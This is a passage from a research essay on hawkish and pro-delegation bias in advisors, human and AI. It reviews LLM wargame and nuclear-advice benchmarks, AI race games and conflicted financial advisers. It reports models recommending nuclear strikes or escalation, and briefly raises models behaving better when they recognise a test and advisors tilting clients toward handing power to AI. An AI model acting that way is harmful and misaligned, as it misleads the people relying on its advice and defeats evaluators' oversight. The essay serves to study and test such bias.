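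Critics have asked whether a hawkish bias is a mistake. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Disagreement Case Study*, argues that inaccurate beliefs can serve people well, as when a salesman sells more because he believes in a poor product. Nations may likewise gain from a bias that signals their resolve. The territory example partly supports him. If only one country overrates its chances at 65 per cent, and its rival knows this, the rival does better to concede between 55 and 60 per cent of the territory than to fight. The overconfident country then gets more than half without a war.

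Kahneman and Renshon replied that even if evolution had given prehistoric bands the right level of aggression, that level might not suit an age of nuclear weapons. Hanson answered that he had never claimed it did, only that nobody knew whether people were now too biased or not biased enough. He eventually gave roughly even odds that the bias is mostly error or mostly useful adaptation.

Dominic Johnson, who led the wargame experiment, has also helped argue that overconfidence can be useful. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Cederman, Johnson and Weidmann (2011) used a computer simulation to argue that overconfidence can help a country in war, for example by strengthening its resolve or helping it to bluff. Johnson and Fowler, in *The evolution of overconfidence*, accept that overconfidence also leads to faulty assessments and hazardous decisions. These arguments support the claim that hawkish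 judgment is beneficial more than the claim that it is accurate, and in the territory example the benefit disappears once both sides are overconfident.

### Whether groups and advisers correct the leader

Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested several of these biases in groups and found them about as strong as in individuals. The results were similar whether the group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones, and slightly more prone to disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applies the findings to the war in Ukraine. He suggests that early setbacks might make Putin more willing to take military risks, and that deliberating with others would be unlikely to restrain him.

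The result makes sense if a group's members share a bias. If every director of the parts company overestimates its strength in a price war, taking a vote will not correct the mistake.

The mix of advisers does seem to affect what presidents decide. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) collected records of 2,685 meetings between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from their background and career. Participants rated as more hawkish gave more hawkish advice, and presidents made more conflictual choices as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own disposition.

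Presidents might call in more hawks when a crisis already looks dangerous, which would produce the same pattern. Jost and colleagues considered several such explanations and still found the effect, but they could not assign advisers to meetings at random. Their main result also doesn't directly test Kahneman and Renshon's thesis that listeners are biased towards hawks, which implies that adding one hawk to a meeting should move a president further than adding one equally able dove.

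### What human advisers gain by sounding hawkish

Advisers may also have personal reasons to recommend force. Hanson reports the economist Bryan Caplan's suggestion that hawkish talk helps the speaker but not the group, because others take it as a sign of loyalty. An adviser who proposes a concession may seem to sympathise with the enemy, even if the concession would help her own country. Hanson put the chance that this explanation is right at about one in four, but offered no direct evidence for it.

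Advisers who dissent can also lose access to the leader. President Lyndon Johnson shut his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation. Leaders sometimes keep one harmless dissenter in meetings so that a decision they have already made appears open to debate. Both practices teach advisers to agree with the leader, but not necessarily to be hawkish, since a president who wanted peace could exclude hawks in the same way. Jost and colleagues also found that the groups advising presidents did not simply match the presidents' own views, so leaders don't filter out all disagreement.

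When a war is going badly, leaders' interests can diverge from their country's. Leaders who started the war may lose office if they give up now and fare no worse if defeated later, so they have reason to welcome an adviser who says it can still be won. How well a leader can judge such advice may depend on what she already knows. Elizabeth Saunders's *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) examines how the balance of foreign policy experience between presidents and their advisers affects decisions about war.

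### How far the analogy reaches AI advisors

In Kahneman and Renshon's account the bias is in the listener, so a perfectly balanced AI advisor could still leave its client too hawkish. Suppose the parts company's rival cuts the price of tractor filters by 15 per cent. The advisor correctly reports that, on the evidence, the rival is equally likely to be clearing old stock or trying to drive the company out of business. If the chair gives the evidence for the hostile explanation twice the weight it deserves, she will put the probability of that explanation at about 67 per cent instead of 50. She may then start a price war that the advisor did not recommend.

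Tests that compare an advisor's answers with a disinterested baseline would not detect this, because the advice matches the baseline. Researchers who put models through simulated crises would also miss it unless they recorded what people believed and decided after reading the advice, as well as what the models recommended.

The same bias could in time make the advisor more hawkish. If raters find a memo about a ruthless rival more perceptive than one about surplus stock, preference training will reward the first kind, and clients who share the raters' bias may prefer to buy it. This could happen even if no client had expressed a view for the advisor to agree with. It is not inevitable, because Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that a suspicious chair might learn more from the harmless explanation, having already thought of the hostile one.

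The analogy is weaker for the advisor's own motives. An AI advisor doesn't have to protect its place in meetings or prove its patriotism, although its supplier can lose a contract. It can also argue both sides for the same client, whereas the leader Kahneman and Renshon describe hears a hawk and a dove who compete for her approval. Having one advisor argue both sides could help the dove's case, but a chair who asks for many pages on what the rival might be plotting could become more suspicious, like the players who spent time imagining each other's motives.

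Business rivalry also differs from war. Directors who negotiate discounts every week may see a discount as something to trade rather than a loss, so loss aversion should affect them less than it would affect a government asked to give up land. A company can also leave a market or merge with its rival, options a country seldom has.

The thesis supports the worry about racing much better than the worry about delegation. Several of the same biases should make a board reluctant to hand decisions to AI. People overvalue what they already have, including control, and prefer familiar arrangements. They bet more on dice they roll themselves, and under stress they favour strategies that make them feel in control, even when these produce worse results. A board that thinks this way would keep its managers longer than the facts justify. The pressure reverses if someone persuades the directors that the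 company will certainly lose its customers unless it follows a rival in handing decisions to AI, because keeping the managers then looks like a sure loss and the handover looks like a gamble that might avoid it.

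## Whether language models give hawkish advice

An AI advisor could recommend confrontation too readily even if its client had none of the hawkish biases that Kahneman and Renshon describe. Most of the evidence on whether models do this comes from simulated military crises, where models often play a head of state instead of advising one. A model playing a leader chooses the actions, usually in a game it is meant to win. Models can behave differently when they decide than when they advise. In Maier and colleagues' charity experiment, for example, the AI model was much more generous when it decided alone than when it advised people.

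A model has a hawkish bias only if it recommends force more often than a disinterested advisor would, so a high rate of escalation is weak evidence of bias by itself.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations in wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the humans. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes a weaker statement from the study, that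 the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the later studies of nuclear crises do not compare models with experts.

### Threats without concessions

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

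In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated the less extreme actions it had chosen.

Nuclear pressure seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes, and after 18 per cent of those at least as severe as using tactical nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 options gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

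Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models act as if any concession would ruin their reputation. The rules of the games may be a simpler explanation. Every game had a winner, so a model that gave up ground came closer to losing. Some scenarios also encouraged boldness, for example with a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Because no humans played the same games, it is hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the models.

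Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. If AI advisors react the same way, telling one that a rival will sign the region's only wholesaler on Friday could change its advice more than the facts justify.

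### Advice to nuclear-armed states

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the AI company Scale AI, tested the advice that language models give. They told each model that it was an advisor on nuclear decision-making and asked it to recommend one action from a list. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. There are 25 each on arms control, another state's nuclear programme and whether to start a nuclear programme.

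The researchers varied which country had to decide and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 responses.

In one escalation scenario, China's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the United States' nuclear arsenal. The model can recommend avoiding escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The table shows the main results for escalation and arms control.

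| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Escalation prompts with five identical answers | Declines arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 53% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 69% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 44% |
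| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 52% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of escalation answers. The models almost never recommended that a state build its own nuclear weapons. When another state was building them, the models mostly chose an option between doing nothing and intervening with full force.

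The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. Across all eight, the five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. People who already want a particular answer can therefore improve their chances of getting it by asking repeatedly. If an advisor recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an aide who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer to take to the president, compared with 20 per cent for an aide who asks once.

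### How the client and the wording change the advice

On average, the models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and 13 per cent for the United States. Claude's rate varied much less, from 7 per cent for Israel to 16 per cent for Pakistan.

Some of this variation may be sound, because an advisor should take its client's position into account. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a model may also be predicting what North Korea would do instead of working out what North Korea should do. Such an advisor would tell a company known for price wars to start another one because that is how such a company behaves.

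Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences to some escalation prompts. The first said that the situation threatened the state's survival, and the second raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, for example by saying that some people advocated one. Together, the sentences raised the rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

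The two sentences always appeared together, so it is unclear whether the threat to survival or the suggestion of a strike had the effect. Both have counterparts in business. For example, a company's chair may write that a rival will destroy the company and that one director wants to cut prices below cost.

### Restraint in a crisis and cooperation on arms control

Arms control is the part of the benchmark closest to racing, because a treaty that limits weapons resembles an agreement between rivals to slow down. Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not reliably support arms control. Gemini recommended avoiding escalation more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of answers. Claude was also among the less forceful models in a crisis, but it declined more often than five of the other seven. A government that chooses an advisor for its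 caution in a crisis therefore cannot assume that it will favour treaties.

The refusal rates are high partly because the models could only choose to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Every arms-control prompt also included an added sentence, typically an official's opinion. In the example the paper prints in full, the sentence is a warning that joining a ban on nuclear tests might help rival states. The researchers didn't test the same prompts without the added sentence, so its effect is unknown.

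### Why these rates do not show a hawkish bias

The benchmark has no correct answers, and no human experts answered the same questions, so it can't show whether the models are too hawkish. All eight models, even GLM, would be too cautious if experts would threaten nuclear force in 30 per cent of these crises, but too hawkish if experts would do so in 5 per cent. Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so sharply that the comparison would have needed answers from a wide range of people.

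The rates also depend on the scenarios and the options. Including more crises in which a state had lost half its arsenal would probably lead any advisor to recommend nuclear threats more often. Four of the five options in a crisis involve threats or force, and two of them are nuclear, so a model that picked at random would recommend threats or force 80 per cent of the time and a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time. All eight models stayed well below both figures, but random choice does not show what a disinterested advisor would recommend.

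ERNIE and GLM answered the same prompts but differed by about 15 percentage points in how often they chose nuclear options. Whatever the right rate is, at least one model's rate must be off by about 7 points or more. The results don't show which model that is, or whether its rate is too high or too low.

Even a panel of experts would not fully settle the matter, because experts may share other people's hawkish biases. If they do, a model that matched their judgments would repeat their mistakes. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the experts the same facts with the two countries' roles reversed and checking whether they judged a threat more leniently when their own side made it.

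### When the instructions favour a strike

Touchent asked nine models to advise Alpha, an invented nation with nuclear weapons whose rival had none. The prompt described the exercise as an academic game. It stated that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and that launching would win at once with no retaliation. It did not mention civilians or ethics. The models had to choose the final move in scenarios where Alpha was losing, level or far ahead.

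Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 per cent of runs in every version of the test. Others launched less often in some versions, and for some of these the rate depended on the language of the prompt. When Alpha was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, the rates were 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Alpha far ahead, launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese.

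The language the model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In runs where Alpha was far ahead, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. With the same prompt and no instruction about language, it had launched in 40 per cent, so one sentence telling it to do all its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

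A possible explanation is that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. In the original English runs with Alpha far ahead, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. However, the researcher chose the moral words to count after reading the answers, and the words may accompany a decision without causing it.

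The game was designed to make launching the winning move, so a high launch rate isn't evidence that a model is more hawkish than its instructions. But the results show that many models will recommend mass killing in a game without being told that it matters who dies. A company's advisor might similarly ignore harm to outsiders if the chair asks only how to win.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and the table shows how much its behaviour depended on the task.

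| Study | GPT-5.2's role | What the task rewarded or asked for | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advisor to a real state | A recommended course of action | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, without a deadline | Leader of an invented state | Defeating the rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader of an invented state | Defeating the rival in time | Every game |
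| Touchent | Advisor to an invented state | Winning, with a launch certain to succeed | 93 to 100% of answers |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a model has more chances to use a weapon in a long game than in a single question. But the range is too wide to call GPT-5.2 simply hawkish or dovish. Its role doesn't explain the range, since it was an advisor in both the most restrained case and the most violent one, and the goal it was given probably matters more.

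### Races to build AI

A short search found no study in which models advise a company or a government on an AI race. Studies of models in nuclear crises are weak evidence of what they would advise. A model may have learned from its training text that nuclear war is a catastrophe and that successful companies move fast, in which case it could advise caution in a nuclear crisis but still encourage a company to launch products recklessly.

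The closest test has models play companies in an AI race. It copies an experiment with human participants by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players choose between Safe and Unsafe development each round. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps, and Unsafe also earns more points in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front wins 100 points but may lose everything:

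chance of losing everything = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and a player who finished behind didn't face that risk. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90. In an exploratory analysis, they chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so and when they were behind. The parts company's board seems to face the same pressure from a rival's example.

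Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave this game to seven models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some models therefore raced much less than people did and others much more. The human players were participants in an experiment, not experts on AI policy.

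A high Unsafe rate can be sensible in this game. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe score 59 points each on average. If one of them always chooses Unsafe instead, it scores about 109 on average when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 12 when it is 90 per cent. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, always choosing Unsafe is better than always choosing Safe even at the highest risk, by 6.8 points to 5.4. A disinterested advisor might therefore recommend racing in some versions of the game. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time on average, but almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

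Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. An advisor should give some weight to a client's appetite for risk, but a chair who casually calls herself bold may not want that to change the advice she gets so much.

Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and warn that a model can choose a valid move without understanding the game. They also tested a small Qwen model, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17 per cent of the time.

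### A direct test of advice on racing

A better test would ask models for advice on an AI race and give them cooperative and competitive options of equal value to the client. Suppose an AI laboratory has planned three months of safety tests when it learns that a rival will release a similar model in six weeks. It could cut the tests short and release first. This would earn £100 million but carry a 10 per cent chance of an accident costing £300 million, so it would be worth £70 million on average. Or it could propose that both laboratories finish their tests under outside inspection. There is a 70 per cent chance that the rival would keep to this agreement, which would then be worth £85 million. Otherwise it would be worth £35 million, so this option would also be worth £70 million on average.

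An advisor that cared only about average profit would have no reason to prefer either option. One that disliked large losses would prefer the agreement, so this test would also need a baseline from a panel of disinterested experts. The researchers could then raise or lower the value of the agreement until the advisor's recommendation changed. If the panel switched to the agreement at £65 million and the advisor only at £80 million, the advisor would be treating racing as if it were worth £15 million more.

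The test should offer equal numbers of cooperative and competitive options and let the model propose others, since the arms-control results suggest that a forced choice can hide conditional cooperation. Only some files should include a deadline, and only some should report that the rival has already cut its own tests. A matching set of files about two farm machinery makers, with the same figures, would show whether any tilt was specific to AI.

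If the experts split evenly between the options, about 195 different files would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point tilt. Asking the same question five times would measure consistency but couldn't replace new files. The researchers could also repeat the test with the model as the laboratory's chief executive. If its choices in that role matched its recommendations as an advisor, games in which models play leaders would be much better evidence about the advice they give.

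## What conflicted human advisors do to their clients

Researchers who test an AI model's advice rarely know why the model gave it. Economists can study human advisers more easily because they can see who pays an adviser, compare the advice with what the client needed, and sometimes check what the adviser did with their own money.

### What a biased advisor can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice from someone with a stake in the answer. An advisor knows a fact that the client doesn't and sends her a message. The client then chooses an action that affects them both.

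Suppose the fact is the share of its sales decisions that the parts company would do best to hand over to AI, and that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chair wants to hand over exactly that share, but the advisor wants her to hand over 0.1 more, and she knows this. Each of them loses more the further the action is from what they want:

chair's loss = (truth − action)²

advisor's loss = (truth + 0.1 − action)²

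The advisor can't credibly give the client an exact number. If she believed it, the advisor would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the advisor would say 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer message can be credible, because the advisor can then exaggerate only by a large amount. Suppose the advisor says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The chair's best response is the middle of the range, so she hands over 0.15 after the first message and 0.65 after the second. If the truth is 0.2, the advisor wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "below". If the truth is exactly 0.3, it wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two actions, so it has no preference. If the truth is higher than 0.3, it prefers to say "above", which is also honest.

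Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course on game theory at MIT, gives the general condition. If the cut-off is c and the advisor's bias is b, the advisor must be indifferent between the two actions when the truth is c:

c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

A bias of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 0.3. Three credible messages would require a bias below about 0.083, so this advisor can send at most two. As the bias grows, the range for "below" shrinks, and at 0.25 it disappears. The advisor would then say "above" whatever the truth was, so the chair would learn nothing and hand over 0.5, as she would without advice.

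Advice with a bias of 0.1 is still worth having, because it cuts the chair's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. It also doesn't push her towards delegation on average. She allows for the bias, so her average action is 0.5, the same as the average truth. But she gets less detail than she would from a truthful advisor. The advisor would also be better off if it could commit itself to telling the truth.

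Awkwardly, the model also implies that a board could do better by delegating a decision to a slightly biased advisor than by listening to it. If the chair let the advisor decide, it would choose 0.1 more than she wanted, and her loss would be at most 0.01, about a third of her loss from taking its advice. This depends on the advisor knowing the right answer and on its bias staying small once it has control, and the parts company could not be sure of either.

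### Clients who take the advice literally

Many clients don't know how biased their advisor is, or don't allow for it. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) extends the model to include clients who believe whatever they hear. In the extended model, the advisor exaggerates and the client's action is biased, but the advisor conveys more information than when every client is wary.

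A simple case, which ignores the ends of the scale, shows how trusting clients can make the largest errors. Suppose an advisor wants its clients to go 0.1 too high on average. Half of them take the advisor's number literally, the other half correct for exaggeration, and the advisor can't tell them apart. The advisor therefore overstates the truth by 0.2. The wary clients subtract 0.2 and get the right answer, while the trusting ones go 0.2 too high, so the average client ends up 0.1 too high.

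The trusting clients lose 0.04 each, more than the 0.031 the original model predicts, while the wary clients lose nothing. If only a quarter of clients were trusting, the advisor would overstate by 0.4 and the trusting clients would lose even more. If all clients were trusting, it would overstate by only 0.1 and they would lose 0.01. Trusting clients therefore lose most when they are a minority, because the advisor exaggerates to make up for the other clients' scepticism.

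### Advisers who agree when it pays

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers to pose as clients. The auditors presented different investment portfolios so that the researchers could see which strategies the advisers supported.

Some auditors appeared to be chasing returns, which means buying whatever has recently gone up. This is usually a mistake, but it suits an adviser who earns money when clients trade. Others held cheap index funds, which copy a market index. These are sensible for most people but leave an adviser little to earn. A third portfolio contained shares in the client's own employer, which is risky because the client could lose both job and savings if the company failed. Selling those shares would be good for the client and would also benefit the adviser by freeing up money for other products.

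The advisers generally failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also recommended actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge more for doing so, even to clients who already had a well-diversified portfolio with low fees.

The advisors told clients who chased returns that they were right, but told clients with index funds that they could do better. Sycophancy alone can't explain this, because an advisor who only wanted to please would have praised both strategies as readily. Such a bias is hard for clients to notice, since each answer sounds like a response to the client's own situation.

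However, the audit could not show what the advisers believed. An adviser who sincerely thought that active managers beat the market would also have told clients to give up their index funds.

### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at how advisers invest their own money. An adviser who recommends expensive funds only for the commission should avoid buying them personally. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested just as they advised their clients to.

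The paper's 2018 working version covers more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients of two firms between 1999 and 2013. The advisers earned commissions on the funds they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests first. About three-quarters of the advisers had a personal portfolio at their firm, so the researchers could compare these advisers' own investments with those of their clients.

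| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investments in index and similar passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly fund charges | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Past-year performance rank of the funds they bought (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |

The advisers and their clients both earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have from comparable passive investments. On the average client's account of 55,300 Canadian dollars, that is roughly 1,700 dollars a year. The advisers made the same mistakes as their clients and traded even more.

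Several findings count against the idea that advisers buy bad funds just to persuade clients to follow. The records include more than 400 people who stopped advising, and they kept choosing funds about as expensive for their type as before. Advisers who had started out as clients had already invested in much the same way before they became advisers. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, because they added even worse funds that the clients didn't hold. They would have had no reason to do that if they bought poor funds only to persuade clients.

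The advice also changed what clients did. When an adviser died, retired or left, most of their clients moved together to a new adviser. Before the move, only 1 per cent of a client's purchases matched the future adviser's purchases within a month. Afterwards the share rose more than fourfold, so clients had not simply chosen advisers who already shared their tastes.

These results don't show that conflicts of interest are harmless. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the paper, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues also point out that a firm's own conflict of interest can lead it to hire advisers who sincerely believe in expensive products. These two firms didn't work that way, because their advisers ran their own franchises and stayed in business if they attracted enough clients. But the market did not drive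 out advisers who held expensive and poorly diversified funds. They had, if anything, slightly more clients than their colleagues.

This is the closest human parallel to an AI advisor that sincerely favours delegation. A supplier that keeps whichever version sells best could end up with a model that overrates AI, without training it to deceive anyone. Removing the supplier's commercial interest afterwards would not change that model's recommendations, just as banning commissions would not change a sincere advisor's beliefs.

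### When advisers profit from action

Estate agents behave differently when their own money is at stake. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compared American agents' sales of their own homes with their sales for clients. The agents' own homes stayed on the market 9.5 days longer and sold for 3.7 per cent more than similar homes they sold for clients.

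The agents' pay explains why. On a £300,000 house, an extra 3.7 per cent is worth £11,100 to the owner but only about £167 to an agent who keeps 1.5 per cent of the price. The agent earns nothing until the house sells, so has a reason to persuade the client to accept an early offer. Unlike the Canadian fund advisers, these agents seem to have known that their advice was not the best for their clients.

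Bankers who advise on mergers have a similar motive, since they usually earn much of their fee only if the deal goes through. But mergers differ so much that it is hard to tell which ones an unconflicted banker would have opposed. The evidence from medicine is clearer, because doctors paid for each procedure make similar decisions about many patients.

In 1997 Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, merged some of the areas it used to set doctors' fees. This raised fees in some places relative to others for reasons that had little to do with local patients. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2 per cent rise in fees led to about 3 per cent more care. Elective procedures such as cataract surgery increased much more than treatments that leave doctors less choice. Some of the increase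 may have come from better-paid doctors working longer hours or buying more equipment, rather than from biased advice. The estimated effects on patients' health were small and statistically insignificant.

Childbirth gives a more direct test of advice, because some patients are doctors themselves. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) found that doctors giving birth in California were about 10 per cent less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers who were not doctors. Only a quarter of the difference arose because the two groups had different providers. Financial incentives had a large effect on caesarean rates among the other mothers but little effect among the doctors.

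Patients who could judge the advice were therefore largely protected from the advisor's conflict of interest. The parts company's sales managers are in a similar position, because they know enough about pricing to question a recommendation to automate it. If the board replaces them, it will be more like the other mothers, less able to judge the advice when its advisor next recommends delegating more to AI.

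### What carries over to AI advisors

A sincerely mistaken advisor can be easier to correct for than a calculating one. Suppose an AI advisor honestly overestimates the right share to delegate by 0.1 every time. If the chair subtracts 0.1, she gets the right share, because the advisor isn't trying to get its way and won't exaggerate more in response. An advisor that did respond to her scepticism could credibly send her only two different messages. But she has to know the size of the error, and the Canadian clients evidently didn't. The advantage could also disappear over several versions of a model. If customers discount a model's advice to delegate and buy less, its supplier may choose a successor that recommends more delegation. The supplier and its models would then together behave like Crawford and Sobel's advisor, even though each model is sincere.

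The test that worked best on human advisers, looking at how they invest their own savings, is hard to apply to AI because a model has no savings and loses nothing if it is wrong. Researchers can ask a model to make a decision itself instead of advising on it, but it still risks nothing, even if it makes the same choice in both roles. Telling the model that its supplier has no stake in the answer is more like studying advisers after they leave the industry. A bias from training could remain, much as the retired advisers still believed in expensive funds.

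Scale is a clearer difference. The advisors in the Canadian study who had personal portfolios averaged about 150 clients each, so one advisor's eccentric belief did limited damage. A popular AI model may advise millions of people. Suppose 100 companies each face a choice that an advisor gets wrong 10 per cent of the time. With 100 independent advisors, about ten companies will make the mistake. With one shared advisor that treats similar cases alike, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will and a 10 per cent chance that all will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but if every company makes the mistake, none will still have the managers who could show the others what they had lost.

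Having many advisers doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In Canada, clients of the same adviser often bought the same fund in the same month, while clients of different advisers seldom did. Yet almost all the advisers made the more expensive mistake of avoiding passive funds. A company that consults three AI models from different suppliers may likewise get three different plans for its sales division, all with AI running the division.

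Shared advice could also make competition harsher. If the parts company and its rival consult the same model about falling sales, each may get advice to cut prices by 5 per cent, based on the assumption that the other won't. Either cut might be reasonable alone, but if both companies cut prices, they lose margin without gaining customers. By contrast, two fund clients who get the same bad advice do much less harm to each other.

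The main advantage of AI advisors over human ones is that they are easier to test. An auditor who visits a financial adviser too often will arouse suspicion, and no two meetings are quite alike. A tester can give an AI advisor 1,000 company files in four versions each: the chair is either keen on the handover or wary of it, and the advisor's supplier gains either from the handover or from keeping the managers. An advisor that only flattered would side with the chair in all four versions. One that behaved like the advisers in Mullainathan and colleagues' audit would side with the chair only when the chair's view suited its supplier, and would otherwise argue against it.

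Test results may not stay valid for as long for a model as for a person. The Canadian advisers' habits hardly changed over ten years, whereas a supplier can replace a model within months, and the new version may have a different bias. A board should therefore repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it does with real clients. A tester can reduce that risk by using files from real companies.

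## Whether an advisor tilted in these ways is still intent-aligned

The Canadian fund advisers who sincerely believed in expensive funds were trying to help their clients, but still cost them money. An AI advisor could also be trying to help its principal while tilting them towards more delegation or harder competition. Whether such an advisor counts as intent-aligned matters because optimists expect aligned advisors to warn people who are about to lose power. If it does, developers could succeed at intent alignment and their models might still not give that warning.

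### Christiano's definition

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gave the same definition on the podcast AXRP (2021) under the name "intent alignment". His example of an aligned agent is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants.

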